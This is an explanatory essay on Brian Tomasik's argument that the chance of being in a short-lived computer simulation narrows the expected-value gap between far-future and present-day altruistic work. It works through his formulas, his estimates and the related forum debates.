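# Brian Tomasik on how the simulation argument dampens far-future fanaticism

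## The case for putting the far future first, and the first doubts drawn from simulations

Some people who try to do as much good as they can believe they can do the most by influencing the next few billion years. On this view, helping people and animals alive today matters mainly for its effects on that distant future. In 2016 Brian Tomasik, who writes on the ethics of suffering, gave a reason to think the gap in value between far-future work and helping now is smaller than they suppose. There is some chance that most of the beings who think and choose exactly as we do live in short-lived computer simulations. If they do, a decision to help others now takes effect in all of those simulations, while a decision aimed at the distant future achieves nothing in most of them. Tomasik roughly estimates that far-future work still does about ten million times as much good, but that is tiny compared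 with the factors its strongest supporters have in mind.

Tomasik makes the argument in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (2016). He dates his first ideas on the subject to 2013 and 2014, wrote the essay in June 2016, and last revised it in March 2018.

### A head count

The case for putting the far future first is mostly arithmetic. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that the future of intelligence descended from Earth might involve about 10^52 people, a figure Tomasik takes from an article by the journalist Dylan Matthews. Fewer than 10^10 people are alive today, so future people may outnumber us by a factor of 10^42 or more. Nobody can steer all those lives, and most attempts to steer any of them will fail. But even if these difficulties make far-future work a trillion times less effective per person, a factor of 10^30 remains,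 so the argument holds even if the work is very unlikely to succeed.

Tomasik calls the extreme form of this view "far-future fanaticism". The fanatic holds that the near-term effects of our actions on creatures alive today are completely negligible compared with the effects on the far future, and matter only as a means of influencing it. Tomasik borrows the word from Bostrom, who used it for a problem in infinite ethics, where a tiny chance of an infinite good can override every other consideration. Tomasik thinks he probably believed something similar himself from about 2006 to 2013. He now distrusts any simple argument that makes one action 10^30 times more important than another, because reality is usually more complicated, though he allows that such an argument might be right. He also points out that even if the fanatic is right, no charity is 10^30 times better than another, because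 near-term work has side effects on the far future and the ratio compares only intended effects.

Most arguments of this kind concern human extinction, since it would forfeit all 10^52 lives at once. Tomasik is a negative utilitarian, meaning that he judges actions by how much they reduce suffering, and he would probably prefer that nobody colonise space. He counts any attempt to make the future less bad as far-future work, whether or not it makes extinction less likely, so an argument only about extinction would not address most of what he cares about.

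### Bostrom's three possibilities

An ancestor simulation is a detailed computer simulation of a civilisation at an earlier stage of history, containing minds that believe their world is real. Basement reality is the level that nobody is simulating. Bostrom's simulation argument is that at least one of three things must be true: almost all civilisations die out before they can run ancestor simulations, almost none of those that can run them choose to, or we are almost certainly living in one.

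This argument also relies on counting. Suppose that only one civilisation in a thousand runs ancestor simulations, but that each of those runs a million. There would then be a thousand simulated histories for every real one. People inside a good simulation have the same sort of experiences as people outside it, so someone who knows only that they seem to live on Earth before the colonisation of space should put their chance of not being in a simulation at about one in a thousand. The conclusion can be avoided only if one of the first two possibilities holds for nearly every civilisation. Bostrom does not say that the third possibility is certain, and *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, a paper in the philosophy journal *Analysis*, puts the probability he has defended at around 20%.

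The economist Robin Hanson read an early draft of Bostrom's paper and asked how someone who took it seriously should act. In *How To Live In A Simulation*, Hanson (2001) reasoned that decisions should rest on a weighted average over the worlds you might be living in, so even a modest chance of being simulated should change some decisions. He imagines a simulation of a party at the turn of the millennium, run to amuse one guest from the future and due to end that night. Saving for retirement would be pointless for a simulated guest. Nobody knows anything so specific about their own world. But if few simulations run through the whole of human history, your world is more likely to end soon than if it were real, and you should care less about humanity's future and live more for today. Hanson notes that this holds even if you have very little idea how long a typical simulation lasts.

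In the same paper, Hanson advises readers to care less about other people, since many of them may be crude fakes, and to keep any nearby celebrities entertained. He was asking how to satisfy ordinary human preferences, such as living long and being well thought of, and an altruist can accept his reasoning about time without accepting the rest. Still, Hanson had already raised the basic doubt in 2001 that work that helps only the distant future loses some of its value if the world may stop soon.

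### Pascal's mugging

A second line of thought came from a puzzle about very large numbers. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows stand for repeated exponentiation. 3^3 is 27, 3^^3 is over seven trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of threes with more than seven trillion storeys. 3^^^^3 is far larger still. The threat is almost certainly a lie, but a standard way of assigning probabilities penalizes a hypothesis only for the amount of information needed to describe it, and this number can be described briefly. The probability is therefore not nearly small enough to offset the size of the number. Anyone who multiplies the two together will hand over the money, and will let whoever names a bigger number control their later decisions.

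In the comments on the post, Hanson answered that in a world with N people, very few can be the one on whom all the others depend. The probability that you are that person should therefore fall roughly as 1/N. Multiplying it by the N lives at stake cancels out N, so the mugger gains nothing by raising the number. Yudkowsky called this a leverage penalty, and in the same discussion he restated it in terms of simulations. Wherever anyone has and uses power on that scale, he argued, nearly all minds are "in leaves rather than roots", at the ends of the tree, where they control very little.

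He was not wholly comfortable with the result. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, pictured a mugger who tears open the sky to prove his powers and still cannot persuade his victim, because the penalty is too severe for any evidence a human brain could receive to overcome. Worse, the victim must also reject a well-confirmed theory of physics if it implies that our descendants could be numerous enough. Tomasik thinks the simulation version handles the torn sky better. A universe with enough computing power to save all those people also has enough to simulate vast numbers of fake muggings in which the sky tears open, so most people who witness one are being deceived.

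Yudkowsky has complained that people use "Pascal's mugging" for any appeal with high stakes, whether or not the probability is low. Matthews had made roughly that comparison about far-future charity in his article. Tomasik accepts a weak version of it and calls far-future fanaticism a mild mugging without a mugger. The fanatic's claim is vastly more probable than the mugger's, but it has the same form because it supposes that a few tens of billions of people on Earth, over the coming centuries, hold the fate of 10^52 others.

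Yudkowsky worked through this case with a still larger future, about 10^80 centuries of life, and concluded that the penalty was no obstacle. The prior probability of being among the hundred billion humans on whom all that depends is around 10^-68. Overcoming it takes 226 bits of evidence, and the eyes take in about a megabit every second. Looking around the room is therefore enough, provided that only real Earthlings have that experience. Ancestor simulations would break that condition. Yudkowsky grants that if the same experience occurs in 10^20 simulations for every time it occurs outside one, our probable leverage on the future is diluted, though he adds that it may still be large. In this case it would be, since dividing a stake of 10^80 by 10^20 leaves 10^60.

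Yudkowsky regards the leverage penalty and the simulation hypothesis as largely separate matters. Tomasik thinks they play much the same role, and he prefers the simulation hypothesis because it gives a reason for the penalty, which Hanson had to stipulate. It also lets him talk about copies rather than persons, which avoids another commenter's complaint that Hanson's principle treats "person" as a basic category of nature. A copy of you is any physical process, biological or simulated, that runs your decision-making and therefore chooses whatever you choose. It need not share your whole environment, as long as it receives the same sensory inputs and produces the same behaviour for a while, perhaps a short while. It also need not be created by our descendants, since aliens who study how life and civilisation arise might run simulations with us in them.

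### Stafforini and the 2013 thread

Tomasik traces his interest in the question to a short post on Felicifia, a utilitarian discussion forum. In *The simulation argument and human extinction*, Stafforini (2013) considered how bad human extinction would be under each of Bostrom's possibilities.

If humanity will soon die out anyway, efforts to prevent extinction are mostly pointless. If we are living in a simulation, the simulators will plausibly restart it soon after its inhabitants kill themselves, so little is lost. Extinction is about as bad as classical utilitarians suppose only if our descendants survive but never run ancestor simulations. Anyone who thinks there is a chance that such simulations will exist should therefore regard extinction as much less serious than they did before.

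Neither of the first two steps is secure. Bostrom's first possibility is that almost all civilisations die out early, which still leaves a small chance of survival, and with 10^52 lives at stake, even a small chance matters a good deal. The quick restart is a guess about the habits of beings we know nothing about. A forum member called Arepo later pointed out that the simulators' world might have looser physical limits than ours, in which case a simulated civilisation could still grow to fill its universe, while the civilisation that replaced it might not.

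But Aron Vallinder gave the most damaging reply eleven days later, accepting every step of Stafforini's argument. He supposed that someone gives each of the three possibilities a credence of 1/3. Preventing extinction then keeps its full value in one case and, at worst, has none in the other two, so its expected value falls to no less than a third. That reduction hardly matters here, because a third of 10^30 is still more than 10^29. To make the two kinds of work equal in expected value this way, you would have to be all but certain, to about one part in 10^30, that the second possibility is false. Vallinder thought the point held for any reasonable spread of credences, and it is hard to see how he could be wrong. He also suggested that the simulators might be running worlds like ours to learn how civilisations avoid destroying themselves, which would make research on extinction useful outside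 the simulation as well, though he warned against assuming too much about such beings' motives.

The same objection applies to Hanson's advice. The objection resembles a remark by Michael Vassar, quoted by Tomasik, about a man who thinks he is Napoleon and knows that everyone else who thinks so is in an asylum. He should still act as Napoleon would, because so much depends on what he does if he is right. Likewise, someone who puts the far future first can admit that we are probably simulated and still act as if we were not.

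Tomasik joined the thread in June 2013. He thought the third possibility was the most likely, reasoning that even if only a few universes contain ancestor simulations, those simulations will hold most of the people in our position. He also made a remark that he later developed into his argument, that in a much smaller universe his actions would matter far less because he would have fewer copies to influence.

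Stafforini's argument lowers the value of the far future and leaves the value of helping people now unchanged, while Tomasik's raises the value of helping people now. Tomasik reasons that most simulations are probably short, since the computing power needed for one long simulation could run a great many short ones. Suppose you have a thousand copies, one in the basement and the rest in simulations that will stop within a century or two, and they all act as you do. If you work for the far future, only the copy in the basement has a far future to affect, but if you relieve someone's pain now, a thousand people feel better, provided the simulators have also simulated the person you are helping.

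This changes Vallinder's calculation. If we keep his credence of 1/3 that we are in the third case and use Yudkowsky's figure of 10^20 simulations for each basement reality, far-future work loses no more expected value than before. But the expected value of short-term help is about a third of 10^20 times what it seemed, because every copy gives it. An advantage of 10^30 for the far future therefore shrinks to something like 10^10.

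## How the value of far-future and short-term work is compared

Yudkowsky's figure of 10^20 simulations for every basement reality is fixed, but the number of simulations probably depends on how large the future is, because future civilisations would run them and a larger future could run more. If a fixed share of the future consists of simulated Earths, a future a billion times larger contains a billion times as many of them. Tomasik's main result is that these two increases cancel, so the size of the future barely affects the comparison.

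### The short version

The Center on Long-Term Risk's essay refers readers to a simpler calculation that Tomasik had written earlier. In it, he counts people in units of the 2014 world population, so the present population is 1. Suppose the far future will contain N such populations, and a fraction f of them are simulated people who think they live on Earth around 2014. There are then Nf simulated populations in our apparent position and one real one. Someone who cannot tell which they belong to has a 1/(Nf + 1) chance of belonging to the real one, or about 1/(Nf) when Nf is large.

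Only people in the real population have a far future to affect, and they can affect N populations. Let i be how much more intense experience will be in the future than it is now, and let e be a discount for how much harder the future is to influence. If e is 10^-6, an attempt to help the far future is a million times less likely to make the intended difference. The expected value of far-future work is then

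(1/(Nf)) × N × i × e = ie/f.

Helping people now affects a population of 1, whether or not that population is simulated, so ie/f is also the ratio of the value of far-future work to that of short-term work. This ratio does not depend on N. If f is 10^-4 and N is 10^20, there are 10^16 simulated populations, and multiplying a chance of 10^-16 by a stake of 10^20 gives 10^4. If N is 10^40, the chance falls to 10^-36 and the product is still 10^4. Tomasik's sample values of 100 for i and 10^-6 for e bring the ratio down to 1, which makes the two kinds of work equally valuable.

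N cancels here as it did in Hanson's answer to Pascal's mugger, but this time the 1/N comes from counting simulated people.

### The full ratio

The essay replaces people with amounts of experience, because many future minds may be much simpler or richer than ours. Its unit is the sent-year, the amount of experience in one year of a typical biological human's life. If a fly has a hundredth of a human's sentience, a year of its life adds 0.01 sent-years. Tomasik then needs five quantities:

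- E is the number of sent-years on Earth in the near term, meaning the next century or two.
- N is the average number of sent-years that a civilisation about to colonise space goes on to create. The average includes civilisations that die out before they manage it, since we do not know whether ours will.
- T is how much more it matters to influence one sent-year of the far future than one on Earth today. It may be large, because future minds might have more intense emotions and we might have more control over what they feel.
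- D is the discount for how much harder it is to help beings in the far future.
- F is the share of all far-future sent-years that goes into detailed simulations of planets close to colonising space, including their animals.

For every E sent-years on a real planet at our stage, there are on average NF sent-years on simulated ones. Tomasik first uses the self-sampling assumption, Bostrom's principle that you should reason as if you were randomly drawn from some group of observers. Here the group is all humans who think they live on Earth before space colonisation. The chance that you are a biological human is then E/(E + NF).

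This step applies F to humans, although F covers the home planets of every species, including aliens. It therefore assumes that simulators run Earths in proportion to how common real Earths are among civilisations. If simulators found humans unusually interesting and ran ten times that many Earths, F would have to be ten times larger in the formula, and far-future work would lose up to nine-tenths of its relative value.

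Tomasik treats far-future work as worthless inside a simulation, on the approximation that no simulation runs long enough to have a far future. Its expected value L is therefore the chance of being biological multiplied by N × T × D. Short-term work has the value S = E in either case, as long as the simulation lasts a few decades and includes most of Earth's animals. Dividing L by S gives

L/S = N × T × D / (E + NF) = T × D / (E/N + F).

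E/N is always greater than zero, so the denominator is always greater than F and the ratio is always less than T × D/F. No future, however large, can push it past that ceiling. Here is how the ratio grows if T × D is 1 and F is 10^-4:

| N/E | Chance of being biological | L/S |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 99 |
| 10^4 | 50% | 5,000 |
| 10^6 | about 1% | about 9,900 |
| 10^30 | about 10^-26 | just under 10,000 |

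While N/E is far below 1/F, doubling the size of the future nearly doubles the value of working for it. When N/E is far above 1/F, extra size adds almost nothing. The fanatic in effect sets F to zero, so the ratio becomes T × D × N/E and grows without limit. Tomasik gets his factor of ten million by guessing 10^4 for T, 10^-3 for D and 10^-6 for F.

### Counting every copy

The essay illustrates the formula with a cartoon universe of four civilisations, one of them on Earth. They create 26 blocks of future experience, each as large as E, for an average of 6.5 blocks per civilisation, so N is 6.5E. Earth's own civilisation will create eight blocks, but its inhabitants cannot know that and have to use the average. Three of the 26 blocks are simulated Earths. With one real Earth and three simulated ones, the chance of being biological is 1/4, and L/S is 1/4 × 6.5 × T × D, or about 1.6 × T ×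 D. Without the simulated Earths, the ratio would be 6.5 × T × D.

In the calculation so far, you are one individual who does not know where they are. Tomasik then repeats it on the view that you are all of your copies at once, since they choose whatever you choose. He takes this view from anthropic decision theory, in which you decide on behalf of everyone in your position and set aside which of them you are.

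In the cartoon, you have four copies. If they all work for the far future, the biological one does 6.5E × T × D of good and the other three do none. If they all help their neighbours, each does E of good, for a total of 4E. The ratio of far-future to short-term value is again 1.6 × T × D. In general, you have NF/E simulated copies for each biological one, so far-future work is worth N × T × D and short-term work is worth E + NF. This gives the same ratio Tomasik already had. The number of real Earths does not affect the ratio because it multiplies both values.

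The ratio of far-future to short-term value is the same on both views, but the amounts of good are very different. If N is 10^30 times E, F is 10^-4, and T × D is 1, an individual who might be anywhere values far-future work at 10^4 E and short-term work at E. Someone who counts copies values them at 10^30 E and 10^26 E. On that second view, the far future is as important as the fanatic says, and helping people now is astronomically important too.

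Tomasik also tries cases in which the copies do not match. Suppose that all biological humans run one decision procedure and all simulated humans run another, and that you cannot tell which is yours. Giving each even odds halves both L and S, so their ratio does not change. If every simulated human decides differently, you are again one individual, and your chance of being biological is E/(E + NF). Tomasik kept getting the same expression and thinks the result is fairly robust, though he had not checked every case.

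### When the share of simulations is uncertain

Each of these calculations takes F as known, but nobody knows what it is. When F is uncertain, it matters a great deal whether you count as one individual or as all of your copies. The following example, which is not Tomasik's, keeps T × D at 1 and N/E at 10^30. It assumes a 99% chance that nobody ever runs such simulations, so that F is zero, and a 1% chance that F is 10^-4.

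Someone who counts copies values far-future work at 10^30 E whether or not there are simulations, because the biological copy has the same future ahead of it either way. Short-term work is worth E if there are no simulations and about 10^26 E if there are. With a 1% chance of simulations, the expected value of short-term work is about 10^24 E, since the 99% chance of a single E adds almost nothing. Far-future work is therefore worth about a million times as much (10^30 divided by 10^24).

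Suppose someone sees themselves as one individual and infers nothing about F from their own existence. They are 99% sure that there are no simulations, in which case they are certainly biological and their far-future work is worth 10^30 E. The remaining 1% adds almost nothing to that value. Their short-term work is worth E either way, because they count only the good that they themselves do. Far-future work is therefore worth about 10^30 times as much as short-term work, which again leads to fanaticism.

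The gap arises because the two calculations take averages in a different order. Counting copies amounts to putting the average value of F, here 10^-6, into Tomasik's formula. The individual calculates the ratio for each possible value of F and then averages the ratios, so the smallest values of F dominate the result. Even if the chance that F is zero were one in ten billion, the individual's ratio would be 10^20. Vallinder's reply to Stafforini had the same structure.

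Tomasik's treatment of uncertainty about F depends on counting copies. He separates the possibility that F is tiny from the possibility that it is moderate, and argues that the overall ratio is at most roughly the ratio for a moderate F divided by the probability that F is moderate. In the example, 10^4 divided by 1% gives the same million. He can therefore say that his argument needs only a modest probability of simulations, perhaps 1% or even 0.01%. But this step assumes that the value of far-future work hardly depends on F, which is true only for someone who counts copies. For the individual, the value falls from 10^30 E to 10^4 E when F goes from zero to 10^-4.

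The self-indication assumption also leads to a ratio of a million, without counting copies. It is the principle that, other things being equal, you should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. MacAskill (2020) accepts it in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, while discussing a different puzzle about whether humanity will end soon. In the example, 10^26 times as many people are in your apparent position if F is 10^-4 as if F is zero. Favouring the hypothesis with more people by that factor reduces the chance that there are no simulations from 99% to about 10^-24. Multiplying this by a stake of 10^30 gives a ratio of a million.

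You began 99% confident that nobody runs these simulations and ended almost certain that somebody does. That is a lot to conclude from the fact that you exist, without learning anything about computers or the motives of advanced civilisations. Counting copies keeps the probability at 1% and changes only how much good you do if the simulations exist, which seems to require only a view about choice rather than a discovery about the universe. The two approaches should not be combined, because someone who favoured the crowded hypothesis and then also counted every copy in it would use the number of simulated people twice and get a ratio of 10^4.

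### Acting as if the world were real

The usual defence of far-future work is Vassar's remark about the man who thinks he is Napoleon. Tomasik sets out a version of it in steps. We cannot be sure that we are in a simulation, so there is some real chance that we are not, and that far-future work therefore has astronomical effects. Short-term work cannot have such effects, so far-future work is more valuable.

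Even for one individual, this argument proves less than it seems to if F is known. If F is 10^-4 and N/E is 10^30, the chance of being biological is 10^-26. It is still right to act as if you were biological, but only because a factor of 10^4 remains, and a large enough discount for difficulty would remove it. Vassar's reasoning restores the full 10^30 only if there is a decent chance that simulations are rare or absent, which there surely is.

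MacAskill had considered simulations in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, a 2019 blog post that grew into the chapter. Our descendants would probably study the most influential period in history much more than any other, as historians today write more about the industrial revolution than about fourth-century Indonesia. So if you seem to be living in that period, you have some reason to think you are in a simulation of it. MacAskill argues that reducing the risk of extinction matters much less in a simulation, for reasons close to Hanson's and Stafforini's. Evidence that our time is special should therefore do little to persuade us that it is both special and real. MacAskill is reluctant to rely on this argument, and thinks a more ordinary explanation may be that some of the arguments for our importance are weak.

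This is one individual's reasoning, and it lowers the value of far-future work without raising the value of anything else. The size of the reduction depends on the chance of not being in a simulation, as the Swedish mathematician Häggström pointed out when correcting another writer who had used the chance of being in one. Going from 99% to 99.9% confidence that we are simulated cuts the value of far-future work tenfold, which is still trivial beside 10^30. In the same post, MacAskill says that even a 0.1% chance of living at the most influential time may be enough to put the long-run future first, which is close to Vassar's point.

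Tomasik argues that short-term work can also have astronomical effects. An analogy is a hundred thousand men who each think they are Napoleon. One of them is right, and they all reason in exactly the same way. If they decide to command the army, one battle goes better and the other 99,999 men give orders that have no effect. If they decide to be kind to whoever is next to them, a hundred thousand people are better off. The battle may still matter more, but each man has to take the kindness into account when he decides.

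Whether he should count all of that kindness depends on decision theory. The copies run the same procedure on the same inputs, so he cannot decide to be kind while they decide otherwise. That seems a good reason to treat the decision as one made for all of them. A causal decision theorist, who counts only what an action causes, will reply that the patient's choice does not affect the other copies, so he is responsible for only one act of kindness. Someone who takes that view and also rejects the self-indication assumption can accept all of Tomasik's algebra and still be a far-future fanatic.

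Counting the choices of all your copies raises the value of short-term work relative to far-future work only because most of the copies are assumed to live in worlds that will end soon. If they all lived in worlds with long futures, their number would multiply the value of both kinds of work equally, and the fanatic's ratio between the two would stay the same.

Tomasik's answer, like the reasoning it opposes, relies on an unlikely case with enormous stakes. In the example with uncertain F, almost all the value of short-term work comes from the 1% chance that simulations are common. A person who counts copies is therefore reasoning much as Vassar's Napoleon does. It would be inconsistent to allow this reasoning about the far future but not about helping people now, so the improbability of Tomasik's scenario is a weak objection for a fanatic to make.

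In that example, far-future work comes out better under both ways of counting, by a factor of a million or 10^30. The two would lead to opposite conclusions if the far future were much harder to influence. If T × D were 10^-8 instead of 1, someone who counts copies would find short-term work a hundred times better, while someone who draws no conclusion from existing would still find far-future work better by a factor of 10^22.

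## The numbers, and how large the share of simulations would have to be

Tomasik puts T × D at about 10, far above 10^-8. In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, he gives a value and a reason for each quantity, and warns readers that their own estimates may be quite different. He tries to set each number close to its average over all the possibilities. A few extreme cases can make up most of an average, so his figures are generally higher than his median guesses would be.

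### Tomasik's estimates

Many future minds may feel no more intensely than we do, especially in simulations built for scientific accuracy, but others might feel far more so. Tomasik supposes that 0.01% of the far future's experience is 10^8 times as intense as average experience on Earth. That share alone raises the average to 10^4, his value for T. Without it, T would be about 1, and far-future work would be a thousand times better than short-term work instead of ten million times. The thousandfold figure also applies to any project that could help only the ordinary minds of the future.

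Tomasik sets D at 10^-3, which combines two discounts. One is a factor of 0.1 for uncertainty about which actions help. Someone might think a given action has a 75% chance of reducing the number of wild animals in the near term and a 25% chance of increasing it, a net advantage of 50 percentage points. On many questions about the far future, Tomasik would be only about 53% confident of doing good rather than harm, a net advantage of 6 points, or roughly a tenth as much.

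The other discount is 0.01, because later generations may have different values and override our decisions. Several generations may pass before anyone builds artificial general intelligence, and such a system might not adopt its makers' values or keep its own values fixed as it improves itself. Tomasik notes that people who want to prevent extinction may not need to discount as heavily, since survival does not drift as values do. Removing this discount would raise the final ratio to 10^9.

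F is the hardest to estimate. Tomasik thinks advanced civilisations might spend nearly all their computing on planets like ours, or less than 10^-15 of it. He assumes that 10^-4 of all future experience takes place in ancestor simulations of some kind, which is what you get from a 0.05% chance that our descendants devote 20% of it to them. He then assumes that only 1% of this is set in the period just before space colonisation, because simulators might also study the origin of life, prehistory, or the years after machines overtake us. That makes F 10^-6, and the ratio is

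L/S = 10^4 × 10^-3 / 10^-6 = 10^7.

### What would reverse the result

E/N is negligible here, so short-term work is better only if T × D is smaller than F. F is a share, so it cannot exceed 1. If T × D is 10, far-future work is about ten times better even if the future consists almost entirely of simulated Earths. Tomasik is right that other inputs could have produced a ratio below 1, but changing F alone is not enough. At his value of F, T × D would have to be more than ten million times smaller. He also accepts that far-future work would clearly be better without the discount D, because a civilisation cannot simulate more experience than its computing power allows.

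His earlier sample numbers gave a ratio of exactly 1. In that calculation, i was a hundred times smaller than T is in the essay, e was a thousand times smaller than D, and f was a hundred times larger than F. Multiplied together, these differences account for the whole factor of ten million. None of them is large compared with the uncertainty about the quantities, so the result could easily be wrong by several orders of magnitude in either direction.

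The quantities also affect one another, as a commenter complained under SoGive's post *Thresholds 1 what does good look like for longtermism*. If F were exactly 1, there would be no room for the very intense minds that make T so large, so T would be about 1 and short-term work would be a thousand times better. But those minds need only make up 0.01% of the future's experience, so an F of 0.9999 is compatible with a T of 10^4, which again makes far-future work ten times better.

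### How long an effect lasts

In the discussion where Tomasik gave his sample numbers, another participant questioned the discount of 10^-6. This person had earlier doubted that anyone could influence the far future by spreading good values now, and Tomasik had answered that a single power might well come to control the future and keep it stable enough for those values to survive. The participant found that answer hard to reconcile with the discount, which meant that far-future work was much less likely to succeed than short-term work.

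This is a good objection to 10^-6, because D is an average. Suppose there is a 1% chance that such a power will arise, and that you are a tenth as likely to shape its values as you are to achieve something today. D is then at least 10^-3, the value in the essay, whatever happens in the other 99% of cases.

Tarsney (2020), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, studied how quickly our influence might fade. We may be able to make a good state of the world more likely a hundred years from now, yet hardly affect its probability a million or a billion years from now. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, his main comparison is between two ways to spend a million dollars. Spending it on public health in the developing world yields 10,000 extra years of healthy life on average. The other option is to fund research into preventing pandemics, in the hope of averting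 an existential catastrophe. The value of the research depends on how long its effect lasts, and Tarsney supposes that later events could wipe out that effect at any time.

A simplified example, with numbers that are not Tarsney's, shows how this affects D. Suppose civilisation stays the same size for a billion years, and each year there is a one-in-a-million chance of an event that erases the difference you made without ending civilisation. Your effect lasts a million years on average, a thousandth of the whole future, so D is at most about 10^-3. If civilisation lasts a trillion years instead, your effect still lasts a million years on average, and D falls to 10^-6.

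If the yearly risk is constant, the size of the future does matter, and a longer future favours helping people now. A future a thousand times longer contains a thousand times as many simulated Earths if F stays the same, but you can influence no more of it than before, so L/S falls by a factor of a thousand.

Growth makes D even smaller, because it puts most of the future's experience near the end, when your effect has probably disappeared. In one of Tarsney's models, humanity settles space and the value of civilisation grows with the cube of time. If your effect has a yearly risk r of ending and the future lasts H years, with rH much greater than 1, you can influence about 24/(rH)^4 of the future's value. For a billion years and a yearly risk of one in a million, that share is 2.4 × 10^-11. With Tomasik's values for T and F, L/S is then about 0.24, which favours short-term work.

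But nobody knows the yearly risk, so D must be an average over the possibilities. If we allow a one-in-a-million chance that the risk is practically zero, perhaps because a stable power has taken control, D rises to about 10^-6. Far-future work is then 10^4 times better again, almost entirely because of that one-in-a-million chance. Tarsney similarly finds the case for the far future robust for people who maximise expected value and do not mind relying on tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs. On some plausible views of how the world works, the case depends heavily on those probabilities.

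### The exchange of July 2022

Bergman (2022), in *Some research questions that you may want to tackle*, wrote that nobody had made a complete case for spending the next dollar on the long-term future instead of on animal welfare, even for a utilitarian who gives future people full weight. Zach Stein-Perlman replied that the numbers were overwhelming. He estimated that a well-spent dollar has about a 10^-13 chance of making the future go much better, and that this improvement would be worth more than 10^50 happy lives, for an expected gain of more than 10^37 lives per dollar. He took one happy life as a safe upper limit for a dollar spent on animals. He thought the true gap was smaller, because work for animals also has side effects on the long-term future, but he thought those side effects made up most of the value of that work.

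Lukas Finnveden cited Tomasik's essay and said that a proper comparison should include the good that short-term help does in simulations. Stein-Perlman offered to change the numbers by a factor of 10^12 to account for this, which would still have left the long-term dollar 10^25 times better. Finnveden thought that 10^12 might be too low. He supposed that future civilisations could create 10^50 lives, with a 0.1% chance that they would use 0.01% of that capacity for ancestor simulations. This makes 10^43 simulated lives on average. If each simulation used as much computing as 10^12 lives, there would be 10^31 simulations, and short-term help would do 10^31 times as much good as it seems to.

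Stein-Perlman's 10^37 is larger than this 10^31 by a factor of about 10^6, which is only ten times smaller than Tomasik's ratio. The 10^50 cancels, just as N did, so a fixed correction such as 10^12 cannot be right for futures of every size.

The gap depends on the other inputs. If a dollar had a 10^-19 chance of improving the future instead of 10^-13, the two dollars would do equal good. If only 1% of ancestor simulations covered our period, as Tomasik assumes, the multiplier would be 10^29 and the gap would widen to 10^8. Bergman tended to agree with Stein-Perlman, but thought the matter less clear-cut because reducing animal suffering seems more reliably good than preventing extinction. Tomasik accounts for much the same worry with a discount of 0.1 for not knowing which actions help, which would reduce the gap here from 10^6 to 10^5.

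### Whether simulations keep pace with the future

Finnveden's multiplier grows with the future because he assumes a fixed share of it goes to simulations. A commenter on the SoGive post thought F should be much lower than 10^-6. They argued that if the future is worth 10^30 times as much as this century, the vast majority of simulated experience may well be of the far future rather than of planets like ours. They expected F to be about as small as E/N. F × N would then stay near one Earth, so there would be roughly one simulated Earth for each real one, however large the future became. L/S would be T × D × N/(2E), half of what the fanatic claims. With Tomasik's T × D and an N/E of 10^30, L/S would be 5 × 10^30.

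The commenter's reason does not make F nearly that small. Even if 99.9999% of future experience has nothing to do with planets like ours, F is still 10^-6, which is Tomasik's guess. A better reason to expect F to shrink is that a civilisation simulating planets to learn from them will eventually have learned enough, perhaps after a billion runs, and will use the rest of its computing for something else. In a future a thousand times larger, the share taken up by those billion runs would be a thousandth as large.

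If F varies with N, the average of F is the wrong number to use. The number of simulated Earths depends on N × F, so for someone who counts copies the ratio becomes

L/S = T × D × (average of N) / (E + average of N × F).

The ratio depends mainly on F in the largest futures, because those contain most of the experience. Suppose two futures are equally likely. In one, N is 10^10 times E and F is 1%. In the other, N is 10^30 times E and F is 10^-20. If T × D is 10, the plain average of F, about 0.5%, would give a ratio of 2,000. The correct ratio is about 10^21, almost the same as if the smaller future were impossible. Tomasik's guess of 10^-6 for F is therefore safe only if he would make the same guess for the largest futures he thinks possible.

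Averaging also makes the commenter's conclusion hard to defend, because a best guess that F × N is near 1 is not enough to support it. Suppose N is 10^30 times E and you are almost sure there is one simulated Earth for each real one, but allow one chance in ten billion that F is 10^-6. The average number of simulated Earths is then 10^14, and L/S falls from 5 × 10^30 to 10^17. To keep the fanatic's ratio, you would have to be more certain about what unknown civilisations do than anyone could justify.

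Tomasik had already considered a version of this objection in the Center on Long-Term Risk essay. He imagined civilisations with so much computing power that they could simulate every early planet they might want to explore using a tiny fraction of it. He answers that some civilisations might value ancestor simulations for their own sake, and so would have no reason to stop once they had learned enough. F is therefore at least the share of all computing power that such civilisations control, multiplied by the fraction of that power they spend on these simulations. He guesses that this minimum is probably no lower than about 10^-15 or 10^-20.

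The table gives L/S at several values of F, first with the essay's value of T × D and then with the much lower value from Tomasik's earlier sample numbers. It assumes that N/E is at least 10^30.

| F | L/S if T × D is 10 | L/S if T × D is 10^-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10^-4 |
| 10^-4 | 10^5 | 1 |
| 10^-6 | 10^7 | 100 |
| 10^-15 | 10^16 | 10^11 |
| 10^-20 | 10^21 | 10^16 |

Tomasik supports the floor by pointing out that at least one of the 10^10 people now alive would probably want accurate ancestor simulations for their own sake. But that person would not necessarily control 10^-10 of the computing power. If a single power ran the whole future, its preferences would determine F, and a minority's wishes might have no effect. The floor would then depend on how often, across all civilisations, the powers in charge want such simulations. It is hard to be confident that this happens less than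 once in 10^15 cases, so the floor is plausible. But it is too low to strengthen the case for short-term work much, because at an F of 10^-15, short-term work is the better choice only if T × D is also below 10^-15.

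## What the simulations and the copies would have to be like

Even a large F strengthens the case for short-term work only if most of the simulated planets stop before they have much of a future, and if they contain the people and animals we want to help. Tomasik defends these assumptions in the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, some more convincingly than others.

### How long the simulations last

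Tomasik expects simulations to be short mainly because of the computing power that long ones would need. If simulated people went on to build a computer the size of a planet, the simulators would probably need at least a planet-sized computer to simulate it. He expects most simulations to end quickly and a few to last very long, as with companies or the processes on a computer. A simulation meant to reproduce a real history also becomes less accurate as it runs, because errors accumulate. And the years just before space colonisation are an obvious period to study, since so much depends on them.

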